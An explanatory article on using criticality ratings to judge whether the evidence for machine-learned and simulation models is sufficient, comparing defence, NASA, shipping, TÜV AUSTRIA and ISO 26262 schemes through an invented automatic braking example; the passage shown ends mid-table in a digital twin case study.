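# Using criticality to judge whether the evidence for an AI or simulation model is sufficient

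## What criticality, assurance and sufficiency mean

A criticality assessment rates how much harm could follow if a model, or one part of it, is wrong. Engineers in aviation, medicine, transport, shipping and defence use the rating to decide how much evidence they need before they rely on something, and later to judge whether the evidence they have is enough. The practice predates modern AI, and *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, traces it to failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, in which safety engineers list the ways a component can fail and rank them by their consequences.

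The models may be machine-learned, like a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, or simulations, like a calculation of how hot a spacecraft's heat shield will get. In both cases, a person or a machine acts on the output.

### A braking function, and the parts of a model

As an invented example, with invented numbers, suppose a car driven by a human has an automatic braking function that works in town at up to 50 km/h. A camera delivers 30 images a second. Pre-processing code evens out the brightness and shrinks each image. A detector trained on labelled street photographs draws a box around everything it classifies as a pedestrian. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next and estimates where each person is heading. The braking logic applies the brakes if it calculates that the car is about to hit someone. As a fallback, a radar unit can trigger the brakes when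 it registers something solid close ahead, even if the camera chain has reported nothing.

Real designs look much like this. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through a road-sign detector in a similar chain from camera to brakes. They point out that the detector can cause harm in two opposite ways. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reports a sign that isn't there, the car may stop abruptly and be hit from behind. A pedestrian detector can cause harm through the same two kinds of error.

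It is tempting to call the neural network "the model" and stop there. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) draws the boundary wider: sub-models are models too, and any data that go into a model are part of it. The data matter even more for a learned model, because, as Paterson and colleagues note, developers of machine learning use representative data sets where other programmers would write a detailed specification. A gap in the data is then a gap in the specification. These are the parts of the braking function that may need evidence of their own:

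| Part | In the braking function | An error that could arise there |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelled street photographs | Hardly any show wheelchair users |
| Pre-processing | Brightness and scaling code | After a camera glitch it passes on the same old image |
| Learned component | Pedestrian detector | It misses people against low sun |
| Sub-model | Formula for stopping distance | It assumes too much grip on a wet road |
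| Post-processing | Tracker and braking logic | It drops a person who passes behind a parked van |
| Fallback | Radar | It filters out objects that stand still |

### Assurance, and why it stops short of certainty

The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary standard *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Engineers also use the word for the work of producing those grounds. Both senses require a claim, which is a true-or-false statement that puts limits on a defined property under stated conditions. "The detector is good" is too vague to qualify. Paterson and colleagues give a more precise example: the detector shall correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign stands within 80 metres.

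Evidence is the data an argument uses to support such a claim. ISO/IEC/IEEE list the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits as examples, and records of past use can also serve. The argument explains why a result bears on the claim. A simulation can both provide evidence and require it. If the developers of the braking function test rare accidents in a driving simulator, its output is evidence about the car, but the simulator is also a model, and someone needs evidence that it resembles a real street. NASA therefore wants the data and methods behind a validation assessed as rigorously as the validation itself.

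No amount of evidence makes a claim certain. A single high-definition video frame contains more than six million numbers, and nobody can list all the frames that a camera on a public road might deliver, so testing can cover only a sample of them. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012) describes the limitations of other types of evidence. Analysis depends on the accuracy of its assumptions. Reviews are subjective, and a second reviewer may not repeat the first one's findings. Field experience may come from a different environment and may not have exposed every relevant error. Combining several types of evidence helps because they don't all miss the same things, but some uncertainty remains.

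Doubt can also come from sources other than the evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses Bloomfield and Rushby's three kinds of residual doubt: doubt about the logic of the argument, doubt about the evidence, and doubt about reasoning steps that are valid on paper but unsound in the setting where people will use the system. It adds a fourth kind, doubt about outside conditions and the assumptions made about them. For the braking function, this would include doubt about the assumption that next year's streets will look like those in the photographs.

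Hawkins and Kelly seem to ask for too much when their framework requires "absolute assurance", with no uncertainty left, for the most critical software. Their own account of the limits of evidence rules this out. The next level down, where developers take all reasonably practicable steps and some uncertainty may remain, is closer to what is achievable. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a newer way of building assurance arguments, says more candidly that the premises are reasonable or plausible, and so the conclusions are too.

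Someone could always run another test, so a person or organisation has to decide when to stop. ISO/IEC/IEEE call this decision-maker the approval authority. It is often the customer, and in regulated fields it may be a government body.

### What criticality measures

Criticality combines how bad an outcome could be with how much a faulty system or model would contribute to it. Hawkins and Kelly use the severity of the hazardous outcome and the degree to which the software contributes to it. NASA uses the consequence of the decision and the model's influence on it, which falls as other good information becomes available. Paulsen and colleagues define criticality more broadly, by a component's importance to an organisation's goals and the impact of its loss or poor operation, so their definition covers payroll systems as well as brakes. Criticality is usually expressed as a level on an ordered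 scale, such as Hawkins and Kelly's scale of low, medium, high and critical.

To assess a part's criticality, a team assumes that the part has failed and works out the consequences, however unlikely the failure is. The pre-processing code may be short, well understood and very unlikely to fail, but if it passes on an old image of an empty road while a child steps off the kerb, the rest of the camera chain cannot detect the child. Keeping criticality separate from the probability of failure also matters because the failure rate is usually what the evidence has to establish. If a team lowers its detector's criticality because it expects few failures, it is using an unproven failure rate to justify not proving that rate.

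Some rating schemes do use probability. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly point out in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, sets its levels by how far a function must reduce the probability of an accident. They contrast it with DO-178B, for aircraft software, which puts more weight on severity, and with ISO 26262, for road vehicles, which also considers whether the vehicle remains controllable. But the probability in IEC 61508 is a target the function has to meet, not a forecast of how well it will perform.

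Criticality depends on what people do with a model's output, so it is not the inverse of accuracy, which NASA defines as the closeness of a value in a model to the true value. If the pedestrian detector were used to sort holiday photographs, its accuracy on the same images would stay the same, but its criticality would drop to almost nothing. A criticality result therefore applies to a model in a particular context of use, meaning the question it answers, the setting and its role there.

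Researchers on automated driving also use "criticality" in a different sense, to mean the danger of a traffic situation. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, acknowledge that the term is ambiguous and define it as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. One of the measures they review is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would meet if a simple motion model is right. The braking logic might compute it many times a second, and it falls when a pedestrian steps out and rises when the road clears. When judging evidence, however, the detector's criticality is the same on an empty road at night as it is outside a school, because it depends on the worst harm an error could cause across the whole context of use.

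### Confidence in proportion to risk

Hawkins and colleagues give the plainest statement of the rule behind this practice. They set out four principles that apply to any safety-related software, whatever the stakes. Its safety requirements must address the ways it can contribute to hazards, the intent of those requirements must survive as designers break them down into detail, the software must meet them, and developers must find and deal with any other hazardous behaviour. A further principle, numbered "4+1" because it cuts across the other four, requires confidence in each of them to be "commensurate to the contribution of the software to system risk".

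The rule exists partly because greater possible harm justifies demanding more certainty. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, whose primary flight computer is the single source of control in pitch, roll and yaw. If it fails, nothing else will catch the error, and the pilots may lose control of the aircraft. The computer therefore needed the highest level of assurance, so its makers used triple redundancy and extensive verification, including mathematical proofs.

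The other reason is that effort is limited. Paulsen and colleagues point out that an organisation with finite resources can't protect everything equally. If the braking team spends an hour polishing evidence for the dashboard icon, it has one less hour for the detector. *Assurance 2.0* likewise concludes that assurance ought to be easier and cheaper to achieve at the bottom of the scale.

The arguments from limited effort and from harm usually lead to the same decision, but they conflict when the money runs out. Suppose the team has divided its budget perfectly, with most of it spent on the most critical parts, and the evidence for the detector is still thin. The team has done all that the argument from limited effort requires, but by the argument from harm the detector is not ready. The argument from harm has to take priority, because pedestrians face the same risk from the detector however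 well the team divided its budget. Limited effort is a reason to rank the parts, but a poor reason to accept weaker evidence for the most critical one.

A part's contribution to risk also depends on whether something else can do its job if it fails. At the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, a computerised protection system shares its task with a hard-wired one. Hawkins and colleagues report that the assessors judged the two systems' failure modes to be sufficiently independent, so the computerised system needed less integrity, and therefore less evidence, than it would have alone. In the braking function, the radar might similarly reduce what the camera chain needs, if heavy rain doesn't make both fail at once. Such judgements can be difficult, and Hawkins and colleagues mention long debate over how much risk the software in unmanned aircraft adds.

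### Work done, evidence gathered, safety achieved

People who ask whether a model has had "enough assurance" may be asking how much work went into it, how good the evidence is, or how safe the model is, and the answers can differ widely.

The amount of work done is the easiest thing to count, and many rules are based on it. *Software Safety Arguments* observes that most standards for safety-critical software identify the processes developers should follow at each level. It argues for judging the categories of evidence instead, largely independently of the development process. Hawkins and Kelly go further in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, arguing that the only way to determine whether evidence is sufficient is to consider whether it can support specific, explicit claims. For example, ten thousand hours of motorway driving would take a lot of work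 but provide almost no evidence about driving near pedestrians in town. Work still matters indirectly, because a test result deserves more trust if independent and competent people produced it with sound methods and tools, and if others audited their work.

Good evidence can support the wrong claim. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the runway, and two of the 70 people aboard died. Its software was sensibly required to allow the spoilers and thrust reversers only on the ground. The designers had defined "on the ground" as more than 12 tons on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers alone, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked, with weight on one side only, and the wheel slid on the water without spinning up. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the software did exactly what its specification required. Even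 flawless evidence that it met the specification would not have shown that it could reliably detect when the aircraft was on the ground.

Whether a model is safe depends on the model and its surroundings, regardless of whether anyone has evidence of its safety. A safe detector may have little evidence behind it because nobody has tested it much, and extensive, excellent tests may show that a detector is dangerous. Hawkins and Kelly separate safety from evidence by asking suppliers for a risk argument and a confidence argument. In the first, suppliers explain how they have controlled the software's contribution to hazards. In the second, they explain why anyone should believe the risk argument.

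The same performance score can correspond to different levels of danger. The stop-sign requirement tolerates misses in 5% of frames because the car gets many frames of each sign. If the misses were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. But they are very unlikely to be independent, since low sun that hides a pedestrian in one frame will probably hide her in the next thirty as well. Consecutive misses are therefore probably much more common than that calculation suggests, even if the score is still 95%.

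The evidence for a claim is sufficient when it gives as much confidence as the claim's criticality requires. If the evidence is judged sufficient, people may rely on the model, but this judgment doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

### From criticality to a verdict

For the braking function, the route to that verdict runs as follows.

1. The team writes down the context of use: which streets, speeds and weather, and what the driver is expected to do.
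2. It rates the criticality of the function as a whole, from the harm an error could cause and how much depends on the function's output.
3. It shares that criticality among the parts, from the photographs to the radar, with any relief that an independent fallback justifies.
4. It turns each part's level into a requirement for evidence. This may be a list of activities to carry out, a minimum score for each aspect of quality (a credibility threshold), or a numerical target such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians.
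5. It gathers the evidence and weighs it against the specific claims, first part by part and then for the function as a whole.
6. The approval authority compares the evidence required with the evidence available. If there is a shortfall, the team can gather more evidence, change the design or restrict the use, and if none of these closes the gap, the function stays switched off.

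## How a criticality result is produced and what it leaves out

Most schemes for rating criticality grade harm in broadly similar ways, from trivial to deadly. They differ more in judging how much that harm depends on the software or model. Defence engineers look at how much control the software has over hazardous equipment, while NASA and the shipping industry look at how much a decision relies on the model's output.

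### Severity and control

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, has four severity categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, leave someone totally and permanently disabled, or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. An injury that makes someone miss a day of work is marginal, and anything less is negligible.

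For hardware, the standard pairs severity with the probability of an accident. That doesn't work well for software, because engineers usually write it for one application and have no failure history from which to estimate a rate. The standard therefore pairs severity with a control category, which reflects how freely the software acts and what could stop it. Each combination gives a software criticality index, with 1 as the most critical:

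| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can detect an error and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent mechanism has time to step in, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant: someone or something else completes each command, and several independent mechanisms guard against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
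| Influential: the software informs an operator, who doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose software closes a hangar door heavy enough to crush a mechanic, so the severity is catastrophic. If the software closes the door by itself and nothing can stop it, the index is 1. Adding an independent pressure strip that stops the door on contact makes the software semi-autonomous, but the index stays at 1 because a single safeguard isn't enough to change it at this severity. The index becomes 2 only if an operator has to hold down a button while the door moves and several independent sensors can each stop it. If the software only reports roller wear to maintenance staff, the index is 3.

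The index sets the minimum work needed to find out how much risk the software adds, so the team assigns it before anyone knows how good the software is. The standard specifies that the table, which looks like a risk matrix, "is not an assessment of risk". The standard may change soon. By 2024 a technical working group had found 62 gaps in it, according to a briefing for NDIA, the US defence industry's association.

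### Consequence and influence

The degree of control a model has is a poor measure of its criticality when the model isn't connected to a machine. For example, an engineer may use a simulation to choose the thickness of a heat shield years before launch. An error in the simulation could kill the crew, but *MIL-STD-882E* would probably class it as influential and so give it an index no more critical than 3.

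NASA rates the decision instead. Its consequence scale runs from negligible to catastrophic and covers injuries, damaged equipment, delays, costs and failed missions. Its influence scale depends on what else the decision-makers have to go on:

| Influence: other information available | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling: none | green | yellow | red | red | red |
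| Significant: ample data from a similar system, or another credible model | green | yellow | yellow | red | red |
| Moderate: mainly limited data from the real system and ample data from a similar one | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | red |
| Minor: some data from the real system | green | green | green | yellow | yellow |
| Negligible: ample data from the real system | green | green | green | green | yellow |

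A model with a red result is a clear candidate for NASA's full set of modelling requirements. If the result is yellow, the programme's managers and NASA's technical authority decide whether the model should meet them. If it is green, there is no pressing reason to comply.

For the heat shield, the consequence is catastrophic. If nobody has tested a similar shield and no other credible model exists, the simulation's influence is controlling and the result is red. Ample tests of similar shields would reduce the influence to significant, but the result would still be red. Some flight data from the shield itself would change the result to yellow. More flight data would reduce the influence further, but the result would stay yellow because a potentially fatal decision is never rated green, however much other information is available.

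The American Bureau of Shipping's *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024) adds autonomy to the calculation. The Bureau sets technical rules for ships, and a digital twin is a model that engineers keep matched to one particular ship or machine. Its sample formula for influence is

influence score = 2R + 2 − S

where R is 0 if the model only informs people, 1 if it recommends a decision to a human and 2 if it decides by itself. S runs from 0, for no other data or credible models, to 2, for ample data and another credible model. A score of 0 or 1 means low influence, 2 or 3 medium, and 4 or more high. A fully autonomous model scores at least 4, so its influence is high however much other information exists.

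The Bureau grades consequence by how directly a failure could endanger people, the ship or the environment: not at all (low), eventually (medium) or immediately (high). Criticality is high if either influence or consequence is high and the other is at least medium. It is low if influence is low and consequence is low or medium, and medium in all other cases. An autonomous model whose failure endangers nobody therefore gets a medium rating, whereas NASA would rate it green if the consequence were negligible in every other respect too.

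Both organisations let users adapt their scales, which is sensible because the boundaries are matters of judgement. In the Bureau's formula, for instance, the step from recommending to deciding counts the same as two steps on the scale for other information, and the guidance includes no derivation of that ratio.

### Why the worst dimension decides

A scheme that covers several kinds of harm needs a rule for combining them, because deaths, leaked records and polluted rivers have no common unit. The usual rule is to take the worst. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) applies this rule to machine learning in four criticality levels proposed for the Austrian certification company TÜV AUSTRIA. At level 1, the application can't injure anyone and raises no privacy or ethical concerns. At level 2 it could cause limited, temporary injuries, at level 3 it could kill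 or permanently disable someone, and at level 4 it could do so to many people. Each level also has examples of harm to data, organisations or the environment, and the highest level on any dimension becomes the level of the whole application.

Averaging the levels would be dangerous. An application at level 1 on four dimensions and level 3 on the fifth averages 1.4, which rounds down to the level for harmless software even though someone could still die.

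Taking the maximum also makes the overall level more likely to be too high. Suppose that five dimensions all belong at level 2 and that a team has a one-in-ten chance of rating each too high, independently of the others. The chance that the overall level comes out too high is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This error is cautious but expensive, because the team has to produce more evidence than it needs. The rule protects less against underrating when one dimension is higher than the rest, since underrating that dimension alone is enough to lower the overall level.

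It also leaves open how to count victims. A fault in a braking function might kill one pedestrian, which suggests level 3, but if the manufacturer installs the same software in 200,000 cars, the same fault might kill many people, which suggests level 4.

In 2021, TÜV AUSTRIA could not certify applications at either of those levels. Winter and colleagues limited their audit catalogue to levels 1 and 2, and said that the higher levels needed more research and field experience. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) reported several pilot projects and a certificate on the market. By 2025, when Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues published *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, the emphasis had moved to minimum performance requirements for each measurable property. Developers derive these requirements partly from a risk analysis and test systems against them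 on independent samples. The paper adds that this approach is not an accredited certification scheme and doesn't replace the formal assessment required by the EU's AI Act. TÜV AUSTRIA still offers the certificate, according to its *Trusted AI* page, but only for supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples.

### What a single level hides

A criticality level doesn't show which harm it was assigned for. *MIL-STD-882E* classifies both a death and a $10 million repair bill as catastrophic, and NASA's table does the same for a death and a missed launch window. The difference matters when a team chooses tests. If developers make the pedestrian detector more sensitive, it will miss fewer people but probably cause more false stops. A team that knows only that the function has the highest level could spend its whole budget on missed pedestrians and leave false stops untested.

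A criticality rating also leaves out how uncertain it is. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. Engineers rank a hazard's severity, how often drivers are exposed to the situation, and how easily they can control it. The three ranks together give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. One exposure rank covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. A situation that arises six times a year could go in either. Engineers may also rate exposure by share of driving time instead of frequency, which can give a different rank. Krisper estimates that moving a borderline case from D to C halves the development effort, so a manufacturer has a strong motive to choose C, and the final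 rating does not show that the case was borderline.

A reader also can't tell which safeguards the rating already accounts for. Independent safety mechanisms lower the control category in *MIL-STD-882E*, and other information lowers influence in NASA's scheme. If the braking team lowered the rating of the whole function because of the radar, and later lowered the camera chain's share for the same reason, it would count the radar twice. This mistake is easy to make when different people do the two steps.

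Even a word like "low" may mean different things to a supplier and its customer. A U.S. Air Force supplement for one of its test centres, AEDC, relabels what *MIL-STD-882E* calls medium risk as low, and has its own matrix for software. The team can avoid this confusion with little effort by recording, next to the level, the scale it used, the harm that determined the result, the other levels that seemed plausible and the safeguards it took into account.

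### Cox's criticism of matrices

The risk analyst Tony Cox made a more fundamental objection in 2008. He argued that the ordinary risk matrix, which combines categories of probability and severity, can put risks in the wrong order.

Krisper retells one of his examples, in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an older version of the defence standard, both leaks arguably get the highest frequency rating. A one-ounce spill has negligible severity, so the first leak rates medium overall, while the second rates high. But the first leak spills 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much as the second.

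In some conditions, a matrix ranks hazards less accurately than a coin toss would. For example, a matrix might split probability and harm, each on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.5, and rate a hazard low if both values are below the split and medium if one is above it. If each hazard's probability is 0.75 minus its harm, a hazard with a harm of 0.35 has a probability of 0.40 and rates low, while a hazard with a harm of 0.10 has a probability of 0.65 and rates medium. Yet the expected harm, which is probability multiplied by harm, is 0.14 for the low hazard and 0.065 for the medium one. The matrix reverses every pair of hazards with different ratings, because all the low ones have an expected harm above 0.125 and all the medium ones fall below it. The analysis blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that it is quite common for probability to fall as harm rises.

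The objection also applies to criticality matrices. They have no probability axis, but control and influence stand in for the chance that an error gets through and does harm.

 Designers also tend to add the most safeguards where the harm would be worst, which produces exactly the pattern that Cox warned about.

NASA's matrix can give a lower criticality rating to the model whose errors would cost more on average. Its sample cost scale treats an overrun above 5% of the programme's budget as moderate and one above 15% as catastrophic. A hypothetical $1 billion programme uses two models. An error in model A could waste the entire budget, but other information would catch four in five such errors, so the team rates the model's influence as minor and the result is yellow. Model B is the only basis for a decision that could waste $60 million, so its result is red. On average, an error in A would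 cost $200 million and an error in B would cost $60 million.

Defenders of matrices can reasonably point out that even Cox accepted, in a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, that matrices can be "very useful" when probability and consequence rise together. Matrices are also quick to use and need little or no data. Krisper would rather have analysts estimate a range for each input, simulate many combinations and compare the losses with what the organisation will tolerate. For new software, though, analysts would have to estimate how often it fails before anyone had tested it.

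A matrix is adequate for setting a minimum standard, because a model rated red needs thorough evidence even if some yellow model is worse. It is a poor tool for deciding which of two models should get the last of the budget. Even rough estimates like those for A and B are more informative for that decision than the colours.

### When people rely on a model more than planned

Influence is also hard to rate because it depends on people's habits. Suppose a routing model recommends courses to a ship's officer, who also reads the weather reports, and a bad course could eventually endanger the ship. In the Bureau's formula, R is 1 and S is 1, so the score is 3, and both influence and criticality are medium. If the officer stops reading the reports after a year of good advice, S falls to 0, the score rises to 4, and criticality becomes high, even though the model's code hasn't changed.

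The rating on the Bureau's scale reflects the change because other information counts only if people use it in the decision. Under NASA's table, information counts if it is available, and the weather reports are still on the bridge, so a team that followed the table literally would keep the same rating.

Records of what people do only partly show whether they check the recommendations they follow. An officer who follows 99% of them may have stopped checking, or may have checked every one and found it sound. A training simulator trial that includes deliberately bad recommendations would better distinguish these two cases.

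The American Bureau of Shipping recommends a separate assessment for each use, and suggests preparing evidence at the outset for the highest criticality the owner expects. An announced new use gives a clear occasion to reassess the model, but a gradual increase in reliance does not, so it's safer to rate the model from the start as if people will come to trust it.

### The braking function, rated both ways

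In the invented braking example, the driver remains responsible for watching the road. An error could kill a pedestrian or someone in the car, so the severity is catastrophic under *MIL-STD-882E*. If the function brakes for no reason, nobody can undo it in time, so the software counts as autonomous. If it misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still brake. The team could then argue that the software is semi-autonomous, but the criticality index would still be 1.

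In NASA's scheme the consequence is also catastrophic. The other information is whatever the driver can see. The function matters most when the driver has failed to notice someone, and then there is no other information, so the function's influence is controlling. The result is red, and it would stay red if the team lowered the influence to moderate. The Bureau's method also gives a high rating, because the function acts by itself and a failure could be dangerous immediately.

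The methods part company when the stakes are lower. Suppose the manufacturer also sells a version that works only while parking at walking speed, and the worst plausible harm is a sprained wrist and a few days off work:

| Method | Braking in town | Braking while parking |
|---|---|---|
| *MIL-STD-882E* | Catastrophic, autonomous: index 1 | Marginal, autonomous: index 3 |
| NASA | Catastrophic, controlling: red | Moderate, controlling: red |
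| American Bureau of Shipping | High consequence, high influence: high | High consequence, high influence: high |

Only the defence standard clearly separates the two versions. NASA's result stays red because milder harm does little to lower the criticality when a model is the sole basis for a decision. The Bureau's result stays high if the team regards a sprain as a danger to human safety, because its consequence scale measures how soon danger follows, not how severe the injury is.

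For the town version, the choice of method doesn't change the result, and the team can record the highest level with some confidence. The team notes that missed pedestrians and false stops both determined the result, and that it took no credit for the driver's attention. It also took no credit for the radar, because the radar is part of the function under assessment.

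## Sharing criticality among the parts of a model

The braking function as a whole has the highest criticality level, but its developers also need a level for each part because they have to gather evidence for the photographs, the detector and the radar separately. They can set these levels by tracing which parts could cause the harm and checking whether another part would prevent it. They can also measure how strongly each part affects the output, which helps to find weak points but is less reliable for setting levels.

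### Inheritance

By default, a part takes the level of the worst outcome it can cause. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 applies this rule to requirements. Engineers give each safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake hard without cause", an integrity level from A up to D. Every requirement they derive from the goal inherits its level, and so does the hardware or software that must meet the requirement. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) sets out the rules for passing levels down and for lowering them. Its replacement, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), has a chapter on the same subject and adds example designs and a framework for finding failures that affect several parts together.

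Each part of a model gets the full criticality level for the harm it can cause, however many other parts can cause the same harm. If six parts in a row can each cause a death, all six get level D.

Engineers can find those parts by following the signals backwards from the brakes. *Effort Reduction for Analysis of Safety Critical Software with Criticality Analysis* (Kowalewski, Yu and Klier, 2013) describes a method that starts with the level of a function and uses it to rate the function's outputs, sub-components and inputs. The result shows which parts of a level D function matter to that rating, so developers don't have to build every subsystem to level D. In the braking function, the dashboard icon isn't on the path from camera to brakes, so it doesn't inherit the function's level unless a fault in its software could disturb the detector, for example by using up processor time that they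 share.

### When another part would catch the error

With inheritance alone, a team would have to build nearly everything on the path to level D. ISO 26262 allows some relief through a procedure called decomposition. If two independent parts can each satisfy a requirement, engineers may split its level between them. In the table, QM stands for ordinary quality management without special safety measures:

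| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, every split adds up to the original level. This would make sense if each level meant a tenfold lower chance of failure, because the chances of two independent failures multiply. IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO adapted for road vehicles, uses tenfold steps, but ISO 26262 derives its levels from tables of severity, exposure and controllability, so the comparison is only rough.

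Each part must meet the original requirement by itself. The parts must also be sufficiently independent. Otherwise, both keep the original criticality level. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) repeats the independence condition for automated driving. Two copies of the same software normally get no reduction because both contain the same mistakes. The component that selects between the two parts usually doesn't get one either. Engineers must also consider each requirement individually, since a reduction for one doesn't justify a reduction for another.

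After a split, engineers write the original level in brackets, so B(D) means a level B requirement that came from a level D one. Later readers can see that the rating already includes credit for a safeguard, and are less likely to count the safeguard twice.

In lane keeping, a simple safeguard can take over the most critical task from the complicated software. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain that a driver could not control an extreme steering movement even with both hands on the wheel, so preventing one is a level D task. A limiter on the steering force can do this without interpreting camera images. The driver can probably correct gentler mistakes, so under ISO 26262 the lane-detection software usually needs only ordinary quality management. Its developers still have to show that it performs acceptably, for example by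 failing no more than once in 1,000 hours, but they can do that in road tests. A force limiter would be much less useful for braking, because hard braking is dangerous on a clear road but necessary when a pedestrian steps out.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for neural networks. Developers pair a network that performs a level D function with a simpler monitor, which they can verify to a lower level such as B, and a mechanism that puts the system into a safe state. This reduces the developers' burden less than it seems to, because under ISO's table a network paired with a level B monitor must also reach level B. If the developers can offer only ordinary quality management for the network, the monitor must reach level D. ISO also recommends assigning the higher of the two levels to the monitor, because it is generally smaller and less complex.

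The arrangement also depends on having a safe state. A monitor can prevent a false stop by switching the braking function off, but switching it off doesn't protect a pedestrian the detector has missed. When switching a function off can't prevent the harm, ISO requires developers to show that the independent parts will be available when needed.

BMW's engineers had to deal with the rule that each part must meet the requirement by itself when they developed an automated driving system for motorway traffic jams. Werling and colleagues describe a simplified version in which a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, each feed a separate channel. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request it. All three channels keep the original level B, because every sensor sometimes misses things and so no channel can meet the requirement alone. Otherwise it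 would seem reasonable to lower each channel's level, since a software bug in one channel can neither cause a false stop nor prevent a necessary one. The voting software also keeps level B, and its developers have to analyse the code and run tests that reach every line and branch.

In the same design, however, the software that normally steers and brakes for a comfortable ride is not safety-critical, because the emergency braking takes over if that software doesn't respond sufficiently.

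Werling and colleagues regard the rule that kept the three channels at level B as a limitation of the standard. Their argument is good for programming errors that stay within one channel, but weaker for perception failures, because a single cause can make two channels fail at once. They note themselves that both radar and lidar can have trouble telling a stationary object from the background.

Independence can also change within minutes, for example when heavy rain starts. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) mentions earlier work on verifying the independence and diversity of redundant subsystems at runtime. Such checks could help if they detect the conditions in which two sensors begin to fail together.

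### Ranking parts by sensitivity

Inheritance and decomposition rely on engineers reasoning correctly about what could go wrong, whereas sensitivity analysis relies on measurement. An analyst varies each input or sub-model over a plausible range and ranks them by how much the output changes. For the braking function, the analyst might add errors to the speed reading, the positions of the boxes and the assumed road grip, and compare how much each error changes the speed at which the car hits a dummy.

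Werling and colleagues use the method to find the sources of risk. In one of their examples, a simulated car approaches a vehicle that partly blocks its lane, and the estimated injury rate is about ten times too high. Plots of the simulated runs show that the risk depends mostly on the car's initial speed and that more accurate braking control would reduce it very little. The engineers therefore leave the control system unchanged and limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic in the next lane.

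The ranking depends on how the analyst varies the inputs. The simplest way is to change one at a time, and Werling and colleagues demonstrate its weakness on data generated from a known formula:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

Here y is the distance at which a sensor detects the blocking vehicle, x₁ is how far that vehicle is to the side, x₂ is its angle, and x₃ is the speed of the approaching car. Each x is −1 at its low setting and +1 at its high setting. A fourth factor, rain, has no effect.

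The first experiment starts with all four factors low and raises one at a time, testing five combinations 20 times each. The angle appears not to matter because, at low speed, the two terms containing x₂ become −2x₂ + 2x₂ and cancel out. At high speed they become −4x₂, and changing the angle has four times the effect of moving the vehicle sideways. The second experiment tests all 16 combinations six times each. It takes 96 runs instead of 100, detects the effect of the angle, and gives confidence intervals about a third narrower.

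An analysis that makes small changes around one operating point can miss interactions in the same way. Global methods vary all the inputs across their full ranges and can attribute changes in the output to combinations of inputs, although correlated inputs make this harder.

Even a global analysis covers only the conditions included in it. If the braking team tests rain of up to 3 mm an hour, it learns nothing about a cloudburst. Fallbacks also tend to rank too low. Changes to the radar hardly affect the output while the camera chain is working, but the radar matters most when the camera chain has failed. Werling and colleagues also advise keeping an influence in the risk model if it acts on several redundant parts, even if its effect on each is small, because it may affect the overall risk. A low rank is therefore not enough reason to lower a part's level, although a high rank is a good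 reason to examine the part more closely.

### A digital twin with two sets of criteria

In a case study in the American Bureau of Shipping's guidance, engineers rate a digital twin and its parts separately. The twin represents a small uncrewed underwater vehicle, and software developers use it to find faults in the vehicle's control software before the vehicle goes to sea. The twin combines a virtual ocean, a model of the vehicle with its fins and propeller, models of its sensors, and a solver that calculates its motion. The engineers can link these models into different configurations for different uses.

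They judge the consequences of wrong data by one set of criteria for a component model and by another for a complete configuration:

| Consequence | Wrong data from a component model | Wrong data from the complete twin |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The twin still produces usable data; the model interacts with 1–3 others | The results are only for information and don't feed directly into a vehicle at sea |
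| Medium | The twin runs, but its data may be inaccurate; the model interacts with 3–5 others | Danger is unlikely, but the vehicle may not meet its objectives |
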